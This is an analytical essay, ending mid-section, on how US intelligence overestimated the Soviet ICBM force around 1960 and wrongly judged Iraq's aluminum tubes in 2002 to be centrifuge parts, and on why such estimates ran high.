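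The Soviet test program was in its third year in April 1960, so the ratio is easy to apply. Let F be the number of missiles fired and k the number built for each one fired:

missiles built = k × F

missiles left over = (k − 1) × F

If Soviet factories built 2.5 ICBMs for every one fired, 30 firings would mean they had built 75 and had 45 left. At a ratio of 3, they would have 60 left. If they were building little more than the tests used up, the ratio might be 1.2, and they would have 6 left. A ratio of 3 is 2.5 times a ratio of 1.2, but it leaves ten times as many missiles. Some of those left would also go to ground tests and training, and the rest could not be used without launchers.

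The larger difficulty is that k, like the Bison's production curve, depends on what a government orders. It was about 2.5 in the American programs because the United States was buying missiles for operational units as well as tests. Analysts were trying to find out whether Soviet leaders had done the same.

The committee's working group recognized much of this and warned that the ratio did not necessarily apply to other programs, especially Soviet ones. It also judged that analysts could not predict from the firing rate alone how far production exceeded firings, and it gave no Soviet total. Yet it kept the existing forecast of 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961 because it had found nothing that bore directly on the size of the program.

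### The pause in the tests

The test record also contained a long quiet period. Between June and December 1958, Soviet crews attempted five launches at Tyuratam, including space shots, and all five failed. They fired only two ICBMs in the second half of the year.

Kaplan reports that CIA scientists had noticed the slowdown by the summer of 1958, when they had counted six ICBM tests in all. They did not know how long to wait before drawing a conclusion, and the CIA kept its forecast. Air Force officers suspected that the CIA was missing tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the Atlas, took this suspicion to Senator Stuart Symington and later told Dulles in person that the true number was much higher.

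The agencies eventually disagreed about why testing had paused. According to Garthoff, the Air Force held that the missile worked and the Soviet Union was already deploying it, while the CIA, Army and Navy thought the designers had run into problems. But all four had agreed to the April 1960 production report, which said the pause might reflect final preparations at the series plant. Tests of a Soviet missile with a range of 1,100 nautical miles had also paused for eight months, and the group believed that a new factory had been starting up during that time.

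The comparison with the shorter-range missile was weak. The group had ruled out technical trouble in that program because it saw no evidence of any, and all seven firings before the pause in testing had succeeded. At Tyuratam, however, some firings had failed, which was evidence of trouble. By 1961 analysts generally accepted that the pause there had meant unsolved problems.

The slow testing had some effect on the forecasts. In August 1959 a panel of outside missile experts, whom Dulles consulted regularly, found that Soviet crews had fired only 15 missiles since the panel's last meeting in November, not the 20 to 30 it had expected. The panel concluded that the program was "deliberate", and the agencies dropped the idea that it was a crash effort. Even so, the panel thought the Soviet Union might have 400 to 500 operational missiles by late 1962.

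### Filling the gap with assumed Soviet needs

The forecast that the working group left unchanged came from the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), which the agencies had approved in February. Parkinson and Potter report that the low end of its range depended on the output of one plant and the high end on the output of two plants, neither of which anyone had located.

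The agencies also calculated how many ICBMs Soviet planners would need to cripple the bases of the Strategic Air Command, the US long-range bomber force. With 400 to 500 on launchers in mid-1961, the planners could be almost sure of severely damaging the bases. But the Soviet Union would need a crash program to deploy that many by then, and the agencies saw no sign of one. They estimated a smaller force that would still give Soviet leaders a substantial deterrent and some ability to strike first. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented. He thought the Soviet goal was decisive military superiority and expected 640 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1963.

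The agencies tried again that summer in the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (NIE 11-8-60). They repeated the calculation of Soviet needs but conceded that the answers varied too much with the assumptions to be a reliable guide, and that they had too little direct evidence to establish the scale of production or deployment. They then drew up three "illustrative" programs, and most of the intelligence chiefs chose one.

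| Program | Launchers by mid-1963 | Who thought it closest to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | Director of Central Intelligence |
| B | 700 | Air Force |
| C | 200 | Army and Navy |
| Between A and B | 400–700 | State Department, Joint Staff and the defense secretary's assistant for special operations |
| Actual force | 91 | |

The agencies counted launchers because each one required fuel storage, checkout equipment and housing, which made it a better measure of the effort than the missile alone. But they had found no operational launchers outside the test range. Programs A and B also posed much the same threat until the end of 1960, so observations made that year could hardly have shown which was closer to the actual Soviet program. The choice between them depended heavily on what each intelligence chief believed about Soviet aims, and Parkinson and Potter counted 36 dissenting footnotes.

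In one of those footnotes, the Army's intelligence chief wrote that much of the direct evidence consisted of "negative indications". He thought the other agencies were wrong to reject this evidence as insufficient, and that doing so led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

By April 1960 the working group on deployment had examined about 95 suspected launch areas, confirmed only Tyuratam and rated four others as possible. An analyst who later joined the search describes it in the NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* and points out that the April finding contradicted the estimate then in force, which put 35 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1960.

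CIA analysts had also used American experience to work out what a large program would involve. Roland Inlow, who led the production group, estimated that 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. U-2 aircraft had covered only part of the Soviet Union, which could explain why the analysts had not seen the launch sites, but not why they saw so few other traces of such an effort. Parkinson and Potter write that this problem baffled the analysts, yet the Director chose program A.

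### What changed in 1961

The U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended on 1 May 1960, when a Soviet missile shot down Francis Gary Powers's aircraft. Corona, a secret program of photographic satellites, replaced them. In August its first fully successful satellite returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined, according to Bird and Bird.

The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but they covered far more ground, which mattered more for this problem. Although a single photograph can prove that a launch site exists, analysts can rule out a large force only by looking at most of the places where it could be. In 1960 they had seen too little of the country to do that. As coverage grew during 1961, they found that the suspected sites were either something else or still in an early stage of construction.

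Other sources supported the photographs. In October 1960 an ICBM exploded at Tyuratam and killed or injured hundreds of people. Moscow announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. US analysts gradually worked out what had happened from an unusual number of flights to the range, followed by months without a launch. The missile was a new type, which they later called the SS-7. Test flights in February and March 1961 confirmed that the Soviet Union was developing a successor to its first ICBM, the SS-6.

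In April 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet military intelligence colonel, first met with British and American officers. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted the world to believe in a huge ICBM force that hardly existed. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. Parkinson and Potter judge that his word alone could not have settled the question, but it supported analysts who thought few missiles had been deployed.

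The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) still relied on a hypothetical factory. The agencies assumed that one large plant had started production in early 1959 and increased output over 18 months to a peak of 10 to 15 missiles a month. A steady increase would yield about 90 to 135 missiles, and another year at the peak would add 120 to 180, which agrees with the agencies' rounded total of 200 to 300 by mid-1961. They expected 125 to 200 of these to be available to operational units. They treated launch site construction as the main limit on the force and estimated 50 to 100 operational launchers.

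The agencies no longer agreed about what the lack of confirmed sites meant. In the main text they wrote that they could not tell whether their coverage was too poor or deployment was small. The Army and Navy estimated "a few" launchers, arguing that US intelligence would have noticed a large construction program for such a huge missile. The Air Force estimated at least 120 and said Soviet secrecy was hiding the rest. Under this reasoning, rejecting a suspected site could not lower the estimate, because analysts would, its intelligence chief wrote, undoubtedly identify another to replace it.

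Satellite photographs taken in June and July showed two ICBM complexes. The outside panel met again in September and concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 operational launch pads. On 21 September the agencies issued a new estimate of 10 to 25 launchers and expected little growth in the following months. Stoertz notes in the CIA's history that even this estimate was somewhat high. The next table compares the main forecasts with the launcher counts that analysts later reconstructed.

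| When the agencies made the estimate | Date it applied to | Estimate | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | 500 missiles, which the worked example placed on 250 launchers | 4 in mid-1960, 38 in mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1960 | 35 on launchers | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 on launchers | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 launchers; Army and Navy "a few", Air Force at least 120 | 4 |
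| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | 4 in mid-1961 |

Analysts sharply cut their estimate for mid-1961 within four months, although no Soviet missile had left service. They based the correction on evidence about launch sites and information from Penkovskiy. They still had no count of the factory's output.

### Why the Soviet Union had built so few

The SS-6 was a good rocket but awkward to use as a weapon. It weighed 450,000 to 500,000 pounds, about twice as much as an Atlas. Its fuel could not stay in the missile for long, so each launch site had to store at least five large rail tank cars' worth of propellant per missile. The missile traveled long distances only by rail, and it needed guidance equipment on the ground near the launcher. The first launch area at Tyuratam had taken about two years to build. The SS-7 was smaller, used storable fuel and needed far less equipment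 at the site.

Soviet leaders decided to wait for the newer missiles and deployed only a handful of SS-6s. American analysts listed most of the SS-6's drawbacks in the June 1961 estimate. The U.S. Army and Navy cited these drawbacks to argue that deployment must be small. The other agencies gave more weight to the continued testing of the SS-6, because they assumed that a government would not keep testing a missile it did not mean to deploy widely. But the SS-6 was also the main launcher for the Soviet space program, so its designers had a reason to keep improving it even if the Soviet military wanted very few.

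In his review, Stoertz reports that US intelligence later dated the Soviet decision to 1958. If that is right, Soviet leaders had already chosen a small force before the test firings of 1959 began. The working group inferred from those firings that a factory was supplying missiles to operational units.

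## Iraq's aluminum tubes: inferring a nuclear program from a purchase

American analysts had overestimated how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union would have, but in Iraq they inferred a nuclear program that did not exist. Iraqi buyers had ordered 60,000 aluminum tubes for short-range artillery rockets, and by October 2002 most US intelligence agencies had wrongly concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium.

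### What a centrifuge rotor has to be

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and weapon designers want about 90 percent. A gas centrifuge raises that share slightly by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas inside a rotor, a closed tube that turns in a vacuum. The spin pushes molecules containing the heavier isotope, uranium-238, toward the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the middle richer in uranium-235. Pipes carry the richer gas to the next machine. To reach weapon grade, a plant needs thousands of machines linked in this way, an arrangement engineers call a cascade.

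How well a rotor separates the gas depends strongly on the speed of its wall:

v = π × d × n

Here d is the tube's diameter and n is the number of turns per second. An 81 mm tube turning 90,000 times a minute has a wall speed of about 380 metres per second, which is faster than sound travels in air. The stress in the wall is roughly

σ = ρ × v²

where ρ is the density of the material. The thickness of the wall does not appear in the formula, because a thicker wall is stronger but also has more mass to hold in. Extra thickness mostly adds weight for the bearings and motor to carry. Designers therefore want a strong, light material, a thin wall and a very even tube, since a small imbalance can wreck the machine.

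The dispute involved two old centrifuge designs. Jesse Beams developed one in the United States during the Second World War. It had a thick-walled aluminum rotor, and nobody ever enriched uranium with a cascade of these machines. Gernot Zippe helped develop the other in the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, and its rotor had much thinner walls.

Iraqi engineers had tried both types of centrifuge. In the late 1980s they built a Beams-type machine on their own, but it vibrated, leaked and never came close to its target speed. In 1989 they obtained Zippe-type designs from German engineers. They made about 60 rotors from maraging steel, a very strong alloy, and only four passed inspection. They then imported 30 carbon-fiber rotors and built two machines with them. One was working when the 1991 Gulf War stopped the program.

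### The order and the seizure

Albright (2003), in *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes*, reconstructed the purchase from interviews with the traders and from inspectors' findings. In 2000 Iraq's military industry commission gave a Baghdad trader about $900,000 to buy 60,000 tubes at $15 each. He turned to a trading company in Jordan, which hired an Australian supplier. The supplier, who recalled finding the request on an aluminum industry website, placed the order with a factory in southern China.

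The order called for tubes of 7075-T6, a hard, strong aluminum alloy. Each was to be 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with a wall 3.3 mm thick and an anodized surface (a protective layer of oxide). UN resolutions barred Iraq from buying such tubes in secret, whatever their intended use. The factory had trouble with the coating and had made only about 2,000 tubes by May 2001. The supplier says he heard from the factory that the United States was ready to use military force to stop the shipment. The container left Hong Kong anyway, and the Jordanian government seized it on arrival.

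The CIA had reached its conclusion before the seizure. On 10 April 2001 it told senior officials that the tubes "have little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". DOE published a reply the next day. Its analysts thought the tubes were barely wide enough for a practical centrifuge. They also pointed out that such a large order implied a large plant, but they had seen no related purchases. They thought the tubes were more likely for a conventional weapon but could not yet name one. On 9 May they reported that Iraq had used similar tubes for years to make the Nasser-81, an 81 mm rocket for multiple launchers.

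Both readings of the tubes were available within a month, and neither side changed its view much over the next year and a half, but the official estimate did change. In December 2000 the agencies had agreed that Iraq did not appear to have restarted its nuclear weapons program. In the NIE of October 2002, most of them judged that it had, and that it would probably have a weapon between 2007 and 2009. CIA nuclear analysts told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the tubes were the main reason they changed their minds.

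### The argument for centrifuges

The CIA had a serious case that the tubes were meant for centrifuges. All the agencies agreed that Iraqi engineers could modify the tubes to make rotors. CIA analysts conceded in their first paper that aluminum would be a step backward from the steel machines Iraq had worked on before the Gulf War, but Iraq had used outdated technology before. In the 1980s its scientists had pursued electromagnetic separation, an older and very inefficient way of enriching uranium. Aluminum rotors were also the only kind they had made work at all without much foreign help, and some of those had walls more than 3 mm thick. CIA analysts reasoned that with the German engineers gone and sanctions in force, Iraq would build what it could, even if better designs existed.

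The other half of the argument was that rockets did not need such good tubes. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC), which employed the government's experts on foreign ground weapons, called their use in rockets "highly unlikely". The Iraqi buyers had specified tighter tolerances (the accepted deviations from a stated dimension) than NGIC had seen in any rocket, and they tightened several more in later orders. The buyers worked through front companies and kept looking for suppliers after the seizure. According to one report, Saddam Hussein himself was following the purchase. Iraqi technicians had tested tubes under internal pressure, at a stress similar to that in a spinning rotor. Other Iraqi buyers were looking for magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, all of which a centrifuge plant would need.

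An official who trusted NGIC could reasonably have accepted the rest. If the tubes were badly suited to their ordinary use, even a passable fit with the suspected use would have been some evidence for it. Much therefore depended on how well the tubes suited each use. The next table gives the measurements that the Senate committee compiled, along with evidence about the order from the committee, DOE and Albright.

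| Property | Tubes Iraq sought, 2000–02 | Zippe-type centrifuge | Nasser-81 rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer diameter | 81 mm | 76.2 mm in the closest design | 81 mm |
| Inner diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm | 74.4 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 1 mm | 3.3 mm |
| Length | 900 mm | 332 mm | 900 mm |
| Alloy | 7075-T6 | 2000-series aluminum, T6 hardening | 7075-T6 |
| Tolerances | Tighter than in Iraq's 1980s order | About 0.01 mm, if used as delivered | Looser in the 1980s order |
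| Price per tube | Usually $15–16, at most $17.50 | No figure | Similar in the 1980s |
| Quantity | 60,000, later 114,000 | 10,000–20,000 tubes for two weapons a year | 160,000 in stock in 1989, over 66,000 in 1996 |
| Secrecy | Front companies, but openly faxed specifications | Very secret purchases before 1991 | Ordinary for Iraqi military purchases |

### Dimensions and alloy

The tubes matched the rocket in every dimension but matched the closest Zippe rotor only in inner diameter. CIA analysts nevertheless wrote in July 2001 that the dimensions "match" the Zippe centrifuge, and repeated the claim for more than a year. They gave Zippe's rotor a wall thickness of 2.8 mm in a chart that went into the NIE. They had inferred this figure because Zippe's unclassified report did not state one. DOE analysts asked Zippe, who said that his walls were no thicker than 1 mm.

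The NIE's drafters compared the tubes' length and wall thickness with those of the Beams rotor, which was about 900 mm long with walls 3.2 mm thick. But that rotor's inner diameter was only 69.9 mm, so the tubes did not match its design either. *Technical Difficulties* (Levi, 2004) compares this to finding a creature that weighs as much as a child and stands as tall as an adult, and concluding that it must be human. The drafters' chart also had no column for the rocket. At the meeting on the draft NIE, DOE analysts asked which design Iraq was supposed to be building. The CIA's centrifuge analyst answered that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that he could not speculate.

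To make Zippe-type rotors, Iraqi engineers would have had to cut each tube to less than half its length and remove more than two thirds of its wall thickness. If they kept the thick wall, the rotor would weigh about three times as much as a normal one, and they would have to design a new suspension. DOE thought they would be starting their research over to get a worse centrifuge than the one they had already run. One DOE analyst told the Senate committee that "we should just give them the tubes" if Iraq really meant to make centrifuges this way.

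The alloy, like the dimensions, suggested that the tubes were for rockets. In the NIE, the majority wrote that 7075-T6 aluminum was considerably more expensive than other materials suitable for rockets. Rocket engineers at the Pentagon told the committee that this was wrong and that high-strength aluminum was the usual choice for cheap rockets. American, Russian and Swiss manufacturers used this alloy, as did the Italian makers of the Medusa, an air-to-ground rocket that Iraqi engineers had copied to make the Nasser-81.

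NGIC's error was a major cause of the CIA's mistake, because CIA analysts relied on NGIC's judgment. NGIC's two main rocket analysts told the WMD Commission that they had not known the dimensions of the Nasser-81, although DOE had published them in August 2001. In early September 2002 a CIA officer proposed obtaining the Medusa's specifications, but the agency refused because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The centrifuge analyst gave the Senate committee a different account, saying he had twice asked a foreign government service about the Medusa and received nothing.

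### Tolerances

Tolerances were the CIA's best evidence, and the Senate committee agreed that the Iraqi buyers had asked for tighter ones than rocket makers typically request. But the difference was smaller than NGIC claimed. NGIC had compared the tubes with the US Mark 66 rocket in a chart that left out 25 pages of the Mark 66's tolerances. DOE found that the American tube was the more precisely made once those pages were included. It also noted that makers of bicycle seat posts and aluminum cans work to tolerances at least as tight.

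The tolerances were also wrong for a centrifuge. In 2001 DOE found that several were two to five times looser than an aluminum rotor would need. Machining the wall from 3.3 mm down to 1 mm would also have removed the surface that the Iraqi buyers had specified so carefully. A rocket maker uses the tube at nearly its full length and thickness, and so gets some benefit from a straighter and more even tube.

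The Pentagon engineers called the tubes "perfectly usable" for rockets but unnecessarily precise. When explaining why anyone would pay for the extra precision, they said that an inexperienced engineer copying someone else's design tends to be cautious. UN inspectors later found evidence in Iraq that something like this had happened.

### Price, quantity and secrecy

The NIE's drafters argued that Iraq's willingness to pay up to $17.50 per tube suggested a special project of national interest. Most reports gave a price of $15 or $16, and some were as low as $10. When a DOE analyst asked an American manufacturer for a price on similar tubes without the tight tolerances, the quote was $19.27, higher than even the top price the drafters had cited.

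The size of the order was hard to reconcile with the view that the tubes were for centrifuges. DOE calculated that 12,000 to 16,000 centrifuges with these rotors would produce 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one weapon. Each tube could make more than one short rotor, so the order was enough for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges and eight to ten weapons a year. Only Urenco, the European enrichment company, and organizations in Russia were then known to run more than 10,000 centrifuges. CIA analysts replied that Iraq habitually bought more than it needed and would expect to reject many tubes as flawed.

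NGIC argued that 60,000 tubes were too few for rockets, because Iraq's army could fire that many in less than a week of war. But Iraq had held 160,000 such tubes in 1989. Iraq's rocket factory later made about 50 rockets a day, or 10,000 a year, and at that rate 60,000 tubes would have lasted six years. The NGIC analyst had no estimate of the production rate and did not know about the earlier stock.

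The NIE cited both secrecy and a lack of caution as signs that the tubes were for a nuclear program. It pointed to Iraq's use of intermediary countries, because Iraq had bought nuclear equipment that way before 1991. It also pointed to the buyers' persistence in approaching many foreign suppliers, which broke with Iraq's usual caution. But any Iraqi buyer of these tubes had to use a front company, because the purchase was illegal for both nuclear and conventional military use. CIA analysts who followed Iraq's trade said that Iraq used such companies even for everyday goods it was allowed to import. DOE had noted in April 2001 that Iraq's agents haggled over prices and sought quotations from many suppliers, which seemed more typical of a conventional military purchase.

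On 13 September, the DOE Office of Intelligence's *Iraq* (2002) raised two further objections to the centrifuge explanation. Engineers normally pressure-test rocket motors, because burning fuel pushes outward on the case, but they test centrifuge parts by spinning them. Anodizing was also standard practice in making missiles. A centrifuge did not need the anodized coating, because bare aluminum resists uranium hexafluoride, and the coating might even cause problems.

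### The parts nobody was buying

A real program should leave corroborating signs in other purchases and activities, and a centrifuge plant would have left many. The CIA estimated that Iraq would need 25,000 centrifuges to make two weapons a year. By Albright's count, each centrifuge would have needed two bearings, two end caps and an outer casing, for a total of 125,000 parts besides the rotors. Many of these parts require special metals or oils that Iraq could not legally import. The Senate committee asked for intelligence on attempts to buy such parts in quantity and received none.

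Failing to find evidence means little if analysts would probably have missed it anyway. That was a reasonable argument during the search for Soviet missile sites, but it is weaker for Iraq. Western agencies had easily found the tube order, and if Iraq was really that careless about buying rotors, they should also have found some of the bearings and end caps.

### The spin tests

The CIA also hired contractors to spin the tubes. In the NIE, the majority reported that one tube had reached 60,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) without being balanced first, and called this a rough indication that the tubes were suitable. A working centrifuge of this diameter would run at about 90,000 rpm. Because stress rises with the square of speed, the test put less than half the working stress on the tube.

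On 28 January 2003 the CIA reported that a balanced tube had spun at 90,000 rpm for two hours. It described five tests, four of which had failed or ended early because of imbalance or faulty equipment. After DOE analysts asked questions, the CIA issued a correction in May. The contractors had in fact run 31 tests. One tube had reached 90,000 rpm and run for 65 minutes with no apparent damage, and three others had deformed at speeds between 95,000 and 100,100 rpm.

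CIA analysts took the corrected results as proof that the tubes were strong enough, while DOE analysts took them as evidence that they weren't. Rotors in an enrichment plant run day and night for years, so DOE wanted tubes that could survive speeds up to 108,000 rpm, about 20 percent above the working speed. DOE probably had the stronger argument, because a one-hour test is weak evidence that a tube would last for years. The Senate committee found the CIA's first report misleading at a minimum.

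A successful spin test would have changed little, because every agency had already accepted from basic engineering calculations that properly made tubes of this alloy could spin fast enough to separate uranium. The agencies disagreed about what Iraq wanted the tubes for, which a spin test could not settle. When asked why the CIA had not brought in the Department of Energy, the CIA's centrifuge analyst said that the agency had paid for the tests and was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

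### From the estimate to the Security Council

The CIA and DIA held the majority view in the NIE, and the National Security Agency and the agency that analysed satellite imagery supported them. DOE and INR explained their dissents at length in the body of the estimate. INR relied on DOE for the engineering and added arguments about the purchase itself. A comparison by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, quotes INR's main reasons: the very large quantities, how the Iraqis had tested the tubes and the "atypical lack of attention to operational security".

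The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) reports that a one-page summary for President George W. Bush stated that the State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) and the Department of Energy (DOE) thought the tubes were more likely for conventional weapons. The Director of Central Intelligence testified that he had not known the agencies disagreed about the tubes until mid-September 2002, so before then he could have given the president only the CIA's view.

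By then the claim was public, without the doubts. On 8 September 2002 the *New York Times* reported the tubes on its front page, citing unnamed officials who linked them to centrifuges. The same day Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on CNN that they "really are only suited for nuclear weapons programs". Four days later Bush told the UN General Assembly that Iraq had tried to buy tubes "used to enrich uranium for a nuclear weapon". When the newspaper returned to the subject on 13 September, an official told its reporters that the best experts at laboratories such as Oak Ridge supported the CIA. But the head of Oak Ridge's intelligence office later told the Senate committee that the great majority of the laboratories' experts disagreed with the CIA. In its dossier of 24 September, the British government listed the tubes but said there was no definitive intelligence linking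 them to a nuclear program.

On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the UN Security Council. He acknowledged that experts disagreed about the tubes but said most American experts believed they were for centrifuges. He found it odd that Iraq demanded higher precision than the US Army did for comparable rockets, and described a progression to "higher and higher levels of specification" from batch to batch. But Albright, who had worked with UN nuclear inspectors in the 1990s and publicly criticized the administration's claims, reports that the buyers later relaxed the tolerance on wall thickness. It was ten times tighter in the first order of 2000 than in the 1980s, and only five times tighter in later orders.

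### What the inspectors found

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, had returned to Iraq in late 2002 after a four-year absence, and the tubes became one of their main subjects. They visited the rocket factory, where workers were making propellant and warheads, and found 13,000 finished rockets in a spot check. The factory was using tubes left over from the 1980s, but the Iraqis had stored them outdoors without a coating, and rain had ruined most of them. A corroded tube could make a rocket stick in its launcher, and one rocket had exploded that way. By the end of 2002 about 7,000 good tubes remained, less than a year's supply.

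This explained the order, the anodized coating and the demand for surfaces without flaws. The reason for the tolerances was more bureaucratic. The ministry wanted a better rocket without major design changes, and the factory already had the other parts. An engineer told the inspectors that the tubes' tolerances were the one thing he could improve, and he was not responsible for the overall cost. Each change needed the ministry's approval, so the inspectors checked the paperwork and found that every time he had asked for a change, a matching request had gone out to suppliers.

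Some of the documents supporting the rocket explanation came from unannounced inspections, and they matched purchasing records that foreign suppliers also held. This made it less likely that an Iraqi official had prepared the story for the inspectors, though that remained possible, and the CIA thought the explanation was a cover. The IAEA also consulted centrifuge specialists from the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, who thought it highly unlikely that Iraq could have managed the redesign these tubes would require for use in centrifuges.

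On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for anything except rockets. He also reported no sign of a revived nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later.

### What investigators found after the war

The Iraq Survey Group, which the US government set up to search for the weapons, had access to people and documents that the inspectors lacked. The group concluded, according to the WMD Commission, that Iraq's centrifuge work had essentially ended in 1991 and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. It looked for a program to design an 81 mm aluminum rotor and found none. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had run Iraq's enrichment effort before 1991, said a rotor of that size was possible but impractical.

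The account of Mahdi Obeidi, the former head of the centrifuge program, carries particular weight because he had the means to start rebuilding it. He had kept about 200 drawings, 180 reports and several components hidden since 1991, and he handed them over to the Americans in 2003. He told Albright that he would have returned to the proven designs, that an aluminum rotor would have required too many machines, and that he would have arranged much better security for the purchases.

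A few facts still fit the rocket explanation badly. The Survey Group found drawings showing that the rocket factory had long accepted tubes below the standard it was now demanding from foreign suppliers. Just before the war, it was also accepting lower-quality tubes made in Iraq. The investigators attributed the stricter demands largely to fear and bad management. The head of military industry set unreasonable production targets, and engineers tightened the specifications partly to look as if they were solving the rocket's accuracy problems. A supplier also received an inquiry about 84 mm tubes, which would not fit the rocket, but the investigators could not establish that the inquiry came from Iraq. If Iraqi engineers had wanted wider aluminum for centrifuges, they already had 500 tons of 120 mm shafts, which they were using in rocket production.

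### The step that failed

CIA analysts measured the tubes correctly, knew roughly how many Iraq wanted, and were right that an engineer could make a rotor from one, but they were wrong about what the tubes were for. Nobody had observed a centrifuge plant, so the analysts inferred one from a component that could have gone into it, then calculated how many bombs it might supply. The Senate committee concluded in 2004 that the information available before the war had indicated a rocket program. The WMD Commission agreed that an even-handed reading would have favored rockets, and described the question as largely technical, with critical facts that were known or knowable.

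The error extended beyond the tubes. DOE rejected them as evidence but still joined the majority in judging that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program. Its analysts relied on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, activity at former nuclear sites, and reports, some based on forged documents, that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The magnets were also dual-use, and the intelligence on them pointed to a missile program. The NIE stated that many staff at the planned magnet factory came from the old centrifuge program. CIA analysts later admitted that the staff had instead worked on electromagnetic separation and were probably at the factory because they knew about magnets.

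INR was the only agency that also found this evidence inadequate. Even its analysts believed that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear weapons-related capabilities, but they would not predict when Iraq would have a bomb because they did not see a weapons program under way.

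## Why the estimates erred upward and were slow to fall

All three estimates were too high, and each stayed high after some of the evidence against it had arrived. Historians, investigators and the estimators have suggested several reasons. Most of these fit one case better than the others, so comparing the cases helps to show which causes were general.

### Worst-case estimating

Garthoff offers the broadest explanation, that estimators leaned toward the worst plausible case as insurance. In his account, nobody directly asked whether US policy should prepare for the most likely Soviet threat or the most dangerous one. That was a choice for policymakers, but intelligence officers sometimes made it for them by estimating high. Overestimating could also increase the risk, because Soviet leaders might respond to an American build-up with one of their own.

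Caution can't be the whole explanation, because the same agencies also made serious underestimates, including of Soviet medium bombers. From October 1954 to March 1957, they expected the first Soviet ICBMs to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the actual date. After Sputnik, they moved the date up to 1958 or 1959. Their general attitude to risk had probably not changed much, but Sputnik had shocked them and they had very little information to reassure them. Worst-case estimating does the most damage in those conditions, because the worst plausible case is then far from the likely one.

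The habit reappeared in the 2002 NIE on Iraq, which put the country's chemical weapons stockpile at 100 to 500 tons, although no earlier estimate had gone above 100. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) traces the upper figure to the size of the stockpile before the 1991 war, not to any new information. Giving a range is honest in principle, but the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that people can stress the highest number for political reasons. Its example is a 1999 NIE on foreign missiles, which included "most likely" projections but opened with what Iran "could" test.

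### Mirror-imaging

The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) attributes the bomber gap to mirror-imaging. Estimators presumed that the Soviet Union, which had little experience of long-range bombing, would follow the American example and build a large intercontinental fleet. Garthoff's figures for tanker aircraft support this explanation. In 1954 the agencies expected the Soviet air force, which had no experience of refueling in flight, to have 850 tankers by 1959, but it eventually acquired about 70.

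Mirror-imaging explains the missile gap less well. The United States planned to have 65 Atlas missiles by 1961. If analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union would buy as many ICBMs as the United States, they would have forecast less than half of the 140 to 200 they expected for that year. Analysts used American production ratios and worked out Soviet needs much as an American planner might have, but they did not copy the size of the American program.

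In the Iraqi case, Army analysts judged the tubes against American rockets and expected an Iraqi rocket to be as economical as an American one. CIA analysts, however, accepted that Iraqi engineers might settle for an outdated centrifuge. Either assumption might have been defensible, but together they favored the nuclear explanation.

### Budgets or doctrine

The Air Force gave the highest estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles. It also had the most to gain from them, since a large Soviet force was an argument for more American bombers and missiles. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest estimates of Soviet missiles. Each service may have been defending its budget.

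Some other estimates support this suspicion. For example, the agencies overestimated Soviet submarines and aircraft carriers, for which naval intelligence had primary responsibility. But they underestimated Soviet medium bombers, which were the Air Force's responsibility, even though high estimates of those would have helped its case as much as high estimates of heavy bombers. The State Department had no weapons to buy, yet its estimates of Soviet missiles were nearly as high as the Air Force's. The Joint Staff's intelligence chief agreed with the Army in 1957 that the bomber forecast was too high, then in 1960 chose a missile forecast above the CIA's, a change that a fixed budget interest would not explain.

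Doctrine explains somewhat more. Air Force officers believed that long-range nuclear forces would decide a war, and they assumed that Soviet leaders agreed and wanted decisive superiority. They therefore took a pause in missile tests as a sign that the weapon was ready. In June 1961 the Air Force forecast up to 1,450 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1966. The Soviet force leveled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965 and did not reach 1,450 until 1971. The Air Force kept arguing for higher estimates even after the correction of September 1961, when satellites could increasingly check its claims. This looks more like conviction than a bargaining position, though it can be hard to separate an officer's convictions from his service's interest in a larger budget.

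In the Iraqi case, the interest at stake was the CIA's reputation. *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2010), which grew out of Jervis's work for the government, describes how the CIA's lead analyst on the tubes quickly decided that they were for centrifuges. His superiors passed his conclusion on to policymakers before other agencies had examined the evidence, and the CIA then found it hard to back down. The Director of Central Intelligence was supposed to arbitrate between the agencies, but he also ran the CIA and was closer to its analysts than to those of other agencies.

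### Missing evidence as a sign of concealment

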